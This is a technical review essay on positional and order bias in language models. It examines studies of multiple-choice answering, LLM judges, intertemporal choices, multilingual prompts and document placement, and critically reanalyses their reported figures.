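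In the main text, however, per-prompt prior matching leaves sensitivities of 0.11 to 0.20 on the summary tasks, and its accuracy differs from that of permutation averaging by up to 2.3 points. The matching must therefore have been approximate, or coarser than one set of weights per prompt. The paper describes it as prior matching applied to each input over all orderings, but doesn't say how the weights were found. All the comparisons of summaries of one article may have shared a set of weights, but this is only a guess, based on the prompts labeling the article "Context" and the paper calling the method context-prior matching.

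In the summary tasks, which have two options, exact per-prompt weights would give the same result as permutation averaging whatever caused the sensitivity to order, so their success would not be evidence for any particular cause. Tasks with four options can provide such evidence. Each prompt then has 24 orderings but only three weights that can vary independently, so the weights will remove most of the sensitivity only if the model's preference for each position is similar across the orderings.

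### What remains after position

If the matching were exact, any sensitivity left on four-option questions would come from order effects other than a preference for certain positions. For example, an option might become more attractive when it follows a particular wrong answer. The mixed model in the previous section was an extreme case. It had no positional bias, so per-prompt prior matching would change nothing.

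Llama-7B still had a sensitivity of 0.35 on RACE++ after per-prompt prior matching, though inexact weights may explain part of this. Liusie and colleagues probably added the absolute differences without halving them, because their appendix reports 0.99 for Llama-7B on ReClor, and the halved distance defined in the previous section can't average more than about 0.78 with four options. If so, the figure to compare with the summary tasks is half of 0.35, or about 0.18.

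The values for summaries seem to need no adjustment. They nearly equal the bias values, which makes sense if the average included each ordering paired with itself, since that halves the result when there are only two orderings. Exact matching would have reduced Llama-7B's sensitivity on the summary tasks to zero, but it was still 0.17 to 0.20. The remaining sensitivity on RACE++ is about the same size, so inexact matching could account for all of it.

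The accuracies are somewhat better evidence of other effects. On CosmosQA, permutation averaging beat per-prompt prior matching by 4.4 points for Llama-7B and 4.1 for Llama-13B, larger margins than on any of the summary tasks. This evidence is still uncertain, because averaging 24 runs can also reduce errors unrelated to position.

### Searching for the worst ordering

In *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024) counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly under every ordering of the answer options. By this measure, the accuracy of Llama2-7B on MMLU fell from 40.9% to 6.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Llama2-70B fell from 64.7% to 33.2% and GPT-3.5-turbo from 64.8% to 40.4%.

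A search like this is very demanding. A model that had a 90% chance of being right in each of 24 orderings, independently of the others, would be right in all of them only 8% of the time. The low scores therefore don't mean that most orderings produce wrong answers.

Zong and colleagues also put the right answer in the same position in every question to find out whether a preference for certain positions could explain the drops. In a third test, a model had to answer correctly in all four rotations of the options.

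| Accuracy on MMLU (%) | Original order | Right answer always at A | At B | At C | At D | Right in all rotations | Right in all orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 40.9 | 60.0 | 37.3 | 30.7 | 35.4 | 27.3 | 6.2 |
| Llama2-13B | 52.2 | 36.2 | 58.7 | 59.1 | 54.9 | 35.8 | 18.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 54.7 | 47.3 | 70.0 | 51.7 | 52.0 | 41.4 | 26.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 31.7 | 70.9 | 3.8 | 10.5 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 2.5 |

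For Falcon-7B, position explains nearly everything. The model is right only 3.8% of the time when the answer is at B, so it could hardly survive all the orderings more often than that. Llama2-7B is right 30.7% of the time even in its worst position, and 6.2% is far lower. Zong and colleagues conclude that position bias can't account for the effect, and that the arrangement of the wrong answers matters too. (Their figures for another model, MPT-7B, can't all be correct. It supposedly survives all the orderings on 3.5% of questions, but is right on only 0.8% when the answer is at A.)

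The table alone doesn't prove their conclusion. A fixed bias can hurt performance more in the worst ordering than in any of the position tests, because the search can put the right answer in the least favoured position and the most tempting wrong answer in the most favoured one. The position tests control only where the right answer goes. The rotations have the same weakness, because they never change how far apart the right answer and the most tempting wrong answer are.

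One of the paper's examples also has this problem. A Llama model answered a science question correctly, and still did after options C and D were swapped, which moved the right answer from D to C. When only the wrong options A and B were swapped, the model switched to A. The order of the wrong answers clearly mattered, but an ordinary bias towards A would have the same effect if the option moved there was almost as plausible to the model as the right answer.

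Better evidence comes from a test of Zheng and colleagues' fixed correction. If each model had one fixed bias that multiplied its probabilities, an accurate correction would make its answers the same in every ordering and raise its worst-case accuracy to its ordinary accuracy. For Llama2-7B, the correction raised worst-case accuracy only from 6.2% to 6.4%, while ordinary accuracy with the correction was 42.6%. The changes for three other models were also small, the largest being from 26.3% to 27.7% for Vicuna-13B. Zong and colleagues explain that the correction is the same for every input, while the models' preferences can differ radically between orderings. If they are right, a single fixed bias is not the main cause, but the test doesn't show how much of the remaining effect comes from a separate bias for each question and how much from other effects of order.

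The same study found that the effect of an ordering depends on the labels. When Zong and colleagues changed the labels on ARC-Challenge, Llama2-13B's responses to each ordering had a correlation of 0.76 between capital and lowercase letters, but only 0.36 between capital letters and Roman numerals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an ordering that misled the model with one set of labels often did not mislead it with another.

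Their results also show that averaging over orderings does not always help. When Llama2-7B answered by majority vote over all the orderings, its accuracy on MMLU fell from 40.9% to 33.6%, whereas permutation averaging helped the chat version of the model in every test by Liusie and colleagues. Voting tends to give the wrong answer when a model is right in only a minority of orderings. Llama2-7B was right in fewer than half of the orderings on 9,334 questions and did better on 4,148. Voting slightly raised the accuracy of the stronger InternLM-20B, from 59.1% to 60.3%.

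### Tests on newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of all four conditions on newer models, although a small one could easily go unnoticed. The original results can't be assumed to apply to these models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of law school admission questions changed 0.5% to 6.2% of frontier models' answers and 25% to 30% of small models' answers.

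The closest newer test is by Ok and colleagues, who studied 41 open models, including Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, on 12 benchmarks. They used the method of Zheng and colleagues to estimate one fixed correction for each model and benchmark. They also tried combining each ordering of the options with its reverse by multiplying the two probabilities of each answer. On benchmarks with at least three options, moving the right answer from the worst position to the best changed accuracy by 16.7 points on average. The fixed correction reduced this gap to 9.6 points, and combining the orderings reduced it to 8.2.

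Combining two orderings reduced the number of questions whose answers changed between orderings by about a third. The fixed correction barely reduced that number and mainly changed which positions those answers fell on. So these models have a positional bias shared across questions that one correction can reduce, but most of their unstable answers have some other cause. This resembles the Llama results from 2024. However, Ok and colleagues did not test separate weights for each question, and they say they can't separate question-specific preferences from errors in the estimated correction.

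Stable answers were sometimes wrong. Combining two orderings raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions that a model got wrong in the same way in every rotation also rose, by 6.2 points.

Khan, L and Misri (2026) also offer newer evidence of order effects other than position. In *Bits or permutations?*, they gave 1,200 questions to the small models Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. They averaged each model's probabilities over the four rotations of the options, then did the same for the rotations of the reversed list. Each set of rotations puts every option in every position once, so a preference for a position should largely cancel, even if it is specific to the question. The averaging raised accuracy by 5.3 points for the smaller model and 3.8 for the larger.

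But the two averages still led to different answers on 19% of the questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger. Single orderings from the two sets disagreed 42% and 28% of the time, so averaging removed roughly half of the disagreement. A likely cause of the rest is that the options follow one another differently in the two sets. Position may still account for some of it, because averaging probabilities doesn't perfectly cancel a strong preference for one position.

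Recent studies of language-model judges offer only indirect evidence. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* treats position bias as a property of the model, because judges given the same prompts favoured different positions. But the study averaged the choices over many items, so it can't show whether one judge's bias is the same on every prompt.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) suggests that the bias depends on the question. In replications of two political science studies, a model called JEV compared pairs of statements in both orders. Swapping the statements changed the verdict on a similar share of pairs in each study, 8.8% in the first and 8.5% in the second. Few of these changes were random, because repeating 493 identical requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time. However, the model favoured the statement shown second by 0.036 on the probability scale in the first study, while the net bias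 in the second study was only 0.003. The bias was small even in the first study, and two sets of questions are too few to show how widely it varies.

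## Which features of a prompt change the size or direction of the bias?

A model's positional bias can change with the quality of the options, the uncertainty of the answer and the subject of the choice. Some of these changes affect only the strength of the bias, and a fixed preference for one position could produce them whenever the options are close. In other cases the favoured position itself changes, which a fixed preference can't explain. (Worked examples in the prompt, its language and its length may matter too, and the next section covers them.)

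### Close options make a fixed bias look stronger

Positional bias in judge models is strongest when the two texts are similar in quality, according to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that credits the finding to Shi and colleagues (2024). The same bias on every pair could produce this pattern. Suppose again that a model always multiplies the odds of the first option by 1.5. The table shows what happens as the model becomes more confident in the better option.

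| Belief in the better option | First position's probability when the better option is first | First position's probability when the worse option is first | Average | Does the order change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a tie) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 55% | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 70% | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.58 | No |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.54 | No |

Swapping the order of the options changes the model's answer only when its belief in the better option is below 60%. A dataset of close pairs will therefore produce many changed answers and a dataset of easy pairs very few, even though the model's preference for the first position is the same in both. But on average the model still picks the first option at least half the time, so a bias toward the second position is a sign that the preference itself has changed.

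### Good options and poor options

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found that the direction of the bias changed with the quality of the options. They had models choose the best paint colour for a child's room in one task and the strongest job candidate from a set of résumés in the other. Each task had four quality tiers, and the options within a tier were similarly good. For GPT-4o-mini, the best pair of colours was Aqua Mist and Soft Sky Blue, and the worst was Onyx and Obsidian. The researchers checked the tiers by confirming that models chose options from each tier more often than options from the tier below.

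They ran each pair of colours 50 times in each order and made 192 résumé comparisons per tier, also in both orders. The table shows how often each model chose the first option at temperature 1. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. At 0 the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, and at 1 it samples from its probabilities.

| First option chosen (%) | Best tier | Second tier | Third tier | Worst tier |
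|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98 | 89 | 31 | 21 |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72 | 86 | 60 | 16 |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82 | 83 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, colours | 91 | 16 | 4 | 2 |

Every row starts above 50%, ends below it and crosses it only once. The models favoured the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones, although they switched at different tiers. A fixed preference can't explain the switch, because it would favour the same position in all four tiers. The gap in quality can't explain it either, because the options were close in every tier. A preference for the letter A is also not the explanation, because the question about colours named the two colours without labels.

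The colour results are limited because each model saw only one pair per tier, and Yin and colleagues selected pairs in which neither colour won consistently. Some other difference between Aqua Mist and Onyx could be responsible, although it would be a coincidence for four models to switch in the same direction. The résumés are better evidence, because each tier covered four professions. But GPT-4o-mini wrote all of them, and the weaker ones probably differed in other ways, such as length.

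Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares each option with an implicit standard learned in training. The model might then overrate the first option if that option is above the standard and underrate it if it is below. They have no direct evidence for this, and they say it is unclear how the idea would extend to their results with three options.

In those tests, a model saw all six orderings of three colours, 40 times each. GPT-4o-mini chose the first colour 81% of the time in the best tier, the middle colour 83% in the third tier and the last colour 64% in the worst tier. With résumés, it chose the middle candidate 82% to 92% of the time in every tier but the best. Claude 3 Haiku chose the middle colour 69% of the time in its worst tier. Llama 3 8B did not favour the middle in any tier. At temperature 0, the model chose the first and last of its second-tier colours equally often and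 never chose the middle one.

These results make the ones for pairs harder to interpret, because the second of two options is also the last, so a preference for second place looks the same as a preference for the end of the list. GPT-4o-mini's choices between weaker résumés fit a preference for second place, since it chose the second of two and the second of three, while its choices between the worst colours fit a preference for the end.

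A strong content preference can also outweigh position. When Claude 3 Haiku compared a man and a woman with résumés from the best tier, it chose the first candidate 75.8% of the time when that was the woman and 33.6% when it was the man. By the first section's rule for separating position from content, being first added 4.7 points and being the woman added 21.1. In the worst tier, the model chose the first candidate less than 1% of the time in either order, so position determined almost every choice.

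### A tie or a distorted preference?

When a model switches its answer with the order, it may have no preference between the options and use position to break the tie. This is fairly harmless. Or it may prefer one option and pick the other anyway because of where it stands, which Yin and colleagues call a distortion. At temperature 0 the two cases look the same, because the model picks the same position in both orders. To separate them, Yin and colleagues compare the model's choices at two temperatures, counting both orders equally, and define three kinds of preference:

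- Robust: at temperature 0 the model picks the same option in both orders, and at temperature 1 it picks that option more than half the time.
- Fragile: at temperature 0 it picks the same position in both orders, so each option wins half the time, but at temperature 1 one option wins more than half.
- Indifferent: each option wins half the time at both temperatures.

An example with invented numbers illustrates a fragile preference. Option a is worth 5 to the model, option b is worth 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a boost of 0.2. At temperature 0, the model picks a when a is first (5.2 against 5.1) and b when b is first (5.3 against 5). It always picks the first option, so it appears to have no preference between a and b.

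Temperature 1 adds a uniformly random number between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first option's value. When a is first, it wins if the random number is above −0.1, which has a probability of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. When b is first, it wins if the number is above −0.3, which has a probability of 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. Over both orders, b wins (0.875 + 0.375)/2 = 62.5% of the time and the first option wins 75% of the time, so the model's preference for b becomes visible alongside its positional bias.

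The example also shows how the strength of the bias differs from its direction. If b were worth 5.3, the boost could no longer change the outcome, and the preference for b would be robust. But a boost of 0.2 would favour the first position whatever a and b were worth. To reproduce the results for poor colours and résumés, the boost would have to be negative.

At temperature 0, the model picked the same position at least 98% of the time in all twelve colour tests (three models with four tiers each), so the colours appeared tied. At temperature 1, with 600 runs per test, eight of the twelve showed a statistically significant preference for one colour. The clearest was Llama 3 8B's preference for Hot Pink over Burgundy, 65% to 35%. Five of the twelve résumé tests also showed a preference, and the strongest was 66% to 34%.

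Position can therefore override a real but slight preference. The experiment could not show whether it overrides strong ones, because the researchers had picked the colours to be close. The winning colour's share in the eight tests ranged from 54% to 65%. Three of the results had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, which is weak evidence when a study runs twelve tests. "Indifferent" means only that 600 runs did not reveal a preference.

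Yin and colleagues warn that averaging over orders may not remove the bias, because if the model always picks the first option, both options get a score of one half. Their warning applies to averaging the model's top answers, but permutation averaging uses the probabilities. In their example, it would give option b a score of 0.625, so b would be the answer.

They also propose using the direction of the bias as a signal of quality, so that a strong preference for the first candidate would suggest that both are good. Anyone who tried this would have to find the switching point separately for each model and task. For example, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first of two second-tier colours but the second of two second-tier résumés.

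### Questions that are harder to answer

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino (2025), in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, varied how much a model had to go on. They started with 7,609 questions from SQuAD-it, an Italian reading comprehension test, and made three versions:

- Low uncertainty: the model sees the passage, the right answer and a plausible wrong answer written by Gemini 2.
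- Medium uncertainty: it sees the same two answers without the passage.
- High uncertainty: it sees no passage, and both answers are wrong and irrelevant.

Labruna and colleagues gave five models every question twice, once with the two answers in each order. One of their two measures of bias, Position Consistency, is the share of questions on which a model chooses the same answer both times, so 1 means that order never changes the model's choice.

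Preference Fairness measures the net preference for one position. Its raw score is

(share of choices for the second position × share of prompts with the preferred answer second) − (share of choices for the first position × share of prompts with the preferred answer first)

The researchers rescale this to run from −1 to 1 and drop the sign. Each preferred answer comes first in half the prompts and second in the other half, so the result is the difference between the two positions' shares of the choices. Despite the name, a higher score means more bias.

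Preference Fairness measures bias across a whole dataset, so opposite biases cancel out. A model can therefore score 0 on it, which looks unbiased, while scoring 0 on Position Consistency, the worst possible result.

The paper shows both measures only as bars in a chart, but its accuracies for each order allow a similar calculation. The table below gives the share of valid replies that chose the first answer, assuming the accuracies count invalid replies as wrong. A share of 86% corresponds to a Preference Fairness of about 0.72.

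| First answer chosen (%) | Low uncertainty | Medium uncertainty | High uncertainty | WebGPT | Winning Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55 | 66 | 86 | 73 | 32 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51 | 52 | 41 | 59 | 24 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 51 | 58 | 70 | 65 | 26 |
| Gemini 2 | 51 | 47 | 33 | 48 | 35 |
| Phi4-14B | 51 | 44 | 70 | 64 | 15 |

In the three SQuAD-it versions, the distance from 50% grew with each increase in uncertainty for all five models. It averaged about 1.6 points at low uncertainty, 7.2 at medium and 20.4 at high. Labruna and colleagues say that the bias "grows exponentially", but they did not fit a curve, and could not have done so with these data because the three uncertainty levels are ranked without numerical distances between them.

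Much of this growth is in the strength of the bias, which a fixed preference for one position could produce. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini 1.5 always favoured the first answer, and more strongly when the content provided less basis for choosing. But Phi4-14B favoured the second answer at medium uncertainty and the first at high uncertainty. Gemma-3-12B switched from the first to the second, although its preference at medium uncertainty was very small. Phi4-14B was more accurate when the right answer came second. Labruna and colleagues suggest this may reflect a shift towards reasoning, but a simpler explanation is that the model favoured the second position.

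The versions differed in more than uncertainty. Removing the passage also shortened the prompt, and the instruction changed from choosing the correct answer to choosing the one the model considered more correct, or at least more plausible. At high uncertainty, about a quarter of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini 2 were invalid, so their percentages cover only the questions they answered in the required format.

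The last two columns show a larger reversal. Four of the five models favoured the first text on WebGPT, and all five favoured the second on Winning Arguments. WebGPT contains pairs of answers to open-ended questions, and the models had to choose the more useful one. Winning Arguments contains pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds, and the models had to choose the more persuasive one without seeing the original post.

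Both tasks call for a subjective judgement, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain why the direction changed. Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models learned from online discussions that a stronger argument often follows a weaker one, but the experiment doesn't test this. The two datasets differ in their questions, texts and prompt wording, and any of these differences could explain the change.

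### Choices between money now and money later

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) varied the time horizon and kept the options nearly the same. Each prompt offered $20,000 in six months or a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most prompts also gave a time horizon, from one month to 50 years, and asked for the option with the greatest benefit within it. The three larger sums, two label styles, eight framings of the decision and both option orders made 96 combinations. Each of the 30 models answered all 96 for each of nine horizons and again without a horizon.

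The table shows how often four of the models gave the same answer in both orders.

| Same answer in both orders (%) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No horizon | 98 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 1 month | 29 | 31 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 months | 31 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 months | 73 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 year | 23 | 6 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 years | 65 | 0 | 100 | 98 |
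| 5 years | 83 | 6 | 100 | 94 |
| 10 years | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 years | 100 | 100 | 98 | 90 |
| 50 years | 100 | 100 | 98 | 73 |

According to Rios-Sialer and colleagues, order bias peaks at time horizons of one to five years for most model families. In the extreme case, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model from Alibaba, option order had no effect at six months and ten years, but between those horizons the model nearly always chose whichever option came first. It picked the ten-year option about half the time, and a researcher who did not separate the two orders could mistake this for uncertainty. The question had a right answer, because only the $20,000 option could arrive within one, two or five years.

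A fixed preference for the first position could explain this peak. The six-month horizon matches one option exactly and the ten-year horizon matches the other. As the horizon lengthens, the model's preference has to shift from the earlier sum to the later one, and position could decide the answer while the two are close. But raising the later sum from $100,000 to $500,000 hardly changed the model's behaviour between one and five years, which counts against this explanation because a sum five times as large should settle a close choice. The model may have ignored the amount, however.

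Sensitivity to option order does not always peak at middle time horizons. The Claude models were most sensitive at 20 to 50 years, and GPT-5.4 at 50 years. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 was also unstable at one month, when neither option could pay out in time. The paper's summary describes that model as stable at horizons under six months, but the 31% in the table contradicts this.

This study mainly provides evidence about the strength of the bias. It shows the direction at each horizon only as colours on a chart, and the direction can't be worked out from the rates in the table. For prompts with no horizon, the figures do show the direction for some models. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second position, choosing the ten-year option every time it came second and 23% of the time when it came first. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 favoured the first position at horizons of one to five years, but this is a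 difference between two models and doesn't show that either one changed direction.

### From groups of prompts to single prompts

Most of these experiments compare averages for groups of prompts. If a model favours the first position on average in one group and the second in another, some prompts must differ in direction, because the average rate of choosing the first position can't fall below 50% when every prompt favours it. The averages don't show how many prompts differ, and both groups may contain prompts that go against the majority.

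Yin and colleagues' colour tests are an exception because each figure comes from a single pair of colours, shown in both orders, and so estimates the positional distribution of one prompt. The tests clearly show that the direction of the bias varied between these prompts, but they are much weaker evidence that quality was the reason, because they used only one pair per tier.

Counts for pairs of summaries in *BayesJudge* also suggest that the direction of the bias can vary within one dataset. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 38 pairs, and whichever came second in both orders for 68. For GPT-4o-mini, the numbers were 27 and 273. These two judges were less uniform than Claude-Haiku-4.5, which almost always favoured the second text when order mattered. Chance could explain part of the split, because a judge that answered close pairs at random would sometimes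 pick the first text twice and sometimes the second twice.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports stronger variation. Two judges each showed a significant bias on 24 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini mostly chose the first response on 17 questions and mostly chose the second response or a tie on the other 12, so at least 7 of its 24 significant results went against the first response. But these figures measure positional bias only if the judges saw each pair in both orders. Otherwise, a judge that mostly chooses the first response may just consider it better.

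The clearest evidence on how the strength of the bias varies between individual prompts comes from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The model was tested on 48 pairs of prompts with a two-year horizon and the same 48 pairs with a ten-year horizon. Order changed its answer on all 48 pairs at two years and on none at ten years, so changing the horizon alone was enough to turn the effect on or off for every pair.

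## Do current models and long prompts still show it?

Recent models still show positional bias, but its size depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. GPT-5.2's accuracy hardly changes with the position of the right answer in English, but it varies by 20 points in Chinese. Large models that reason before they answer usually show a small average effect. However, most of this evidence is averaged over many prompts, so opposite biases on individual prompts can cancel out.

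### The same questions with and without examples

Li and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, published in October 2026. They gave about 14,000 MMLU questions to eight models, including Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each model answered every question four times, with the right answer at A, B, C and D in turn. Bias is again the gap between the highest and lowest of the four accuracies.

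The test used four versions of the prompt. The model either gave a letter directly or was first told "Let's think step by step", and the prompt included either zero or five example questions with their answers. The models' thinking modes, in which they write out long reasoning before answering, were off. The table shows the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, five examples |
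|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Of the eight models Li and colleagues tested, the smallest has the largest gap when it answers directly, but the other seven show no clear trend with size when the prompt contains no examples. Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4 has five times the gap of the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2. The paper nevertheless concludes that larger models have less bias. Step-by-step reasoning has a more consistent effect. Without examples, it reduced the gap for six of the eight models, left GPT-5.2 unchanged and slightly increased the gap for DeepSeek-V3.2.

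Worked examples had the largest effect. When the models answered directly, five examples raised the gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B, from 8.6 to 19.8 for Qwen3-30B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The gap shrank for the other five models. Where the gap grew, the examples probably changed the model's preference for one position. A fixed preference could produce such increases only if the examples made a model much less sure of its answers, and examples are supposed to make it more sure.

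The cause is unclear. Li and colleagues suggest that some letters may be the right answer more often than others in the examples, which could teach a model to favour those letters. But in their conclusion they blame an even spread of letters instead, and they did not vary the letters to test either explanation. They also call the effect of examples marginal for the largest models, although examples raised GPT-5.2's gap from 3.6 to 8.1 points when it reasoned step by step.

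A fixed correction estimated without examples could therefore be badly wrong once someone adds them. However, all the questions share the same examples, so these results don't show whether the bias also differs between questions that come with the same examples and instructions.

### The same questions in other languages

Li and colleagues also tested 1,425 translated questions in each of four other languages. The models reasoned step by step without examples, and the table again shows the gap in points.

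| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
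| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. The language with the largest gap varied by model, with Chinese the largest for GPT-5.2, Arabic for Qwen3-32B and Japanese for Qwen3-30B. DeepSeek-V4's gap stayed below 4 points in all five languages.

A fixed preference could account for some of this, because it has more effect when a model is less sure of the answer, and models tend to know less in languages other than English. That doesn't fit GPT-5.2 well, because its gap was only 6.0 points in Arabic and Japanese, so it would have to be much weaker in Chinese than in either of those. The paper doesn't explain the Chinese result. The figures for the other languages come from about a tenth as many questions as the English ones, so differences of a few points between languages could easily be chance, but a difference of 17 points is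 unlikely to be.

### What "nearly immune" leaves open

Li and colleagues describe models in thinking mode as nearly immune to position bias. Their evidence is a set of curves, without exact figures, for two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V3.2's curve was flatter with thinking on. DeepSeek-V4 had little bias even without thinking, and its accuracy fell with thinking on, perhaps because it overthought simple questions.

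Position can affect a model's answers to single questions even when the gap is zero. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions. Of the other 400, it always picks A on 100, B on 100, C on 100 and D on 100. If every right answer is at A, it gets the 600 right and also the 100 on which it always picks A, so it scores 70%. It also scores 70% with the answers at B, C or D, so the gap is zero. But on 40% of the questions, the prompt-level bias is at its maximum of 0.75.

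Counting changed answers avoids this problem. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, one shuffle of the options changed at most 6.2% of a frontier model's answers. Those questions have five options, so a random shuffle puts a different option in a given position 80% of the time. If a model always picked the same position on some of the questions, its answer would change on about 80% of them, so they could make up at most about 8% of the total. On these exams, at least, frontier models can't have had strong hidden biases on many questions.

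The results are less reassuring in Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, a study from August 2026. Ten frontier models rated 200 sentences from film reviews on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), after seeing 25 rated examples. The researchers made three kinds of change:

- Scale: 1 meant very positive and 5 very negative, in both the instructions and the examples.
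- Example order: the same 25 examples appeared in four different orders.
- Example placement: the examples came before the sentence, after it, or half on each side.

The table shows the percentage of sentences whose rating changed. At temperature 0.7, the researchers also ran the same prompt twice to see how often ratings changed at random.

| Ratings changed (%) | Scale reversed | Example order | Example placement | Same prompt twice, temp. 0.7 | Scale reversed, temp. 0.7 |
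|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 24.0 | 22.5 | 5.0 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5 | 18.0 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5 | 18.0 | 32.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.5 | 24.5 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0 | 30.5 | 34.0 | 16.0 | 21.0 |
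| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5 | 33.0 | 39.4 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.0 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.5 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

Wang and colleagues call all 30 results at temperature 0 (the first three columns) significant because their confidence intervals exclude zero. That is a weak test, since a single changed rating is enough to pass it. The last two columns give a more informative comparison, in which reversing the scale changed more ratings than repeating the prompt did for every model. The difference was statistically significant for six of the ten.

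However, reversing the scale changes more than the order, because people normally use 5 for the best rating. A model may therefore write 5 for a glowing review even when the prompt defines 5 as very negative. Placing the examples after the sentence also moves the blank for its rating away from the end of the prompt, so a model may lose track of what to fill in. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 26 points in this layout.

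Reordering the examples is the cleanest of the three tests, because the sentence, the scale and the examples stay the same. It changed 10% to 33% of ratings, counting a rating as changed if any of the four orders gave a different result. Random variation could explain some of these changes for some models, but probably not for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Repeating a prompt at temperature 0.7 changed none of its ratings for the 200 sentences, while reordering the examples changed 18%. This is sensitivity to order rather than positional bias as defined here, because the model isn't choosing among the examples.

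In the same study, thinking reduced some effects of the prompt's arrangement but increased another. On average over five datasets, turning it on for Qwen3-8B reduced the changes from moving all of the examples after the sentence by 21.0 points and the changes from moving half of them by 18.3 points. It increased the changes from reversing the scale by 9.4 points.

### Moving one passage

Twenty documents can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, which is too many to test, so researchers move only the document that contains the answer and leave the rest in one order. Because they use the same question and documents in every run, they don't need to average over orderings to cancel out the content.

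This shortcut can confuse the effect of position with the effect of neighboring documents. For each position of the relevant document, the other 19 can be arranged in 19! ways, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷, and researchers usually try only one. If a particular document beside the relevant one misleads the model, the error can look like an effect of position. The test also gives no positional distribution, only a list of right and wrong answers for each question.

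Li and colleagues placed the relevant document 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th among 20 documents, using 500 questions in each of English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and between 2.1 and 3.5 for the other seven models. The average gap across all eight models was 3.1 points in English, 4.0 in Chinese, and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish. Most models still did best with the relevant document near the start or end.

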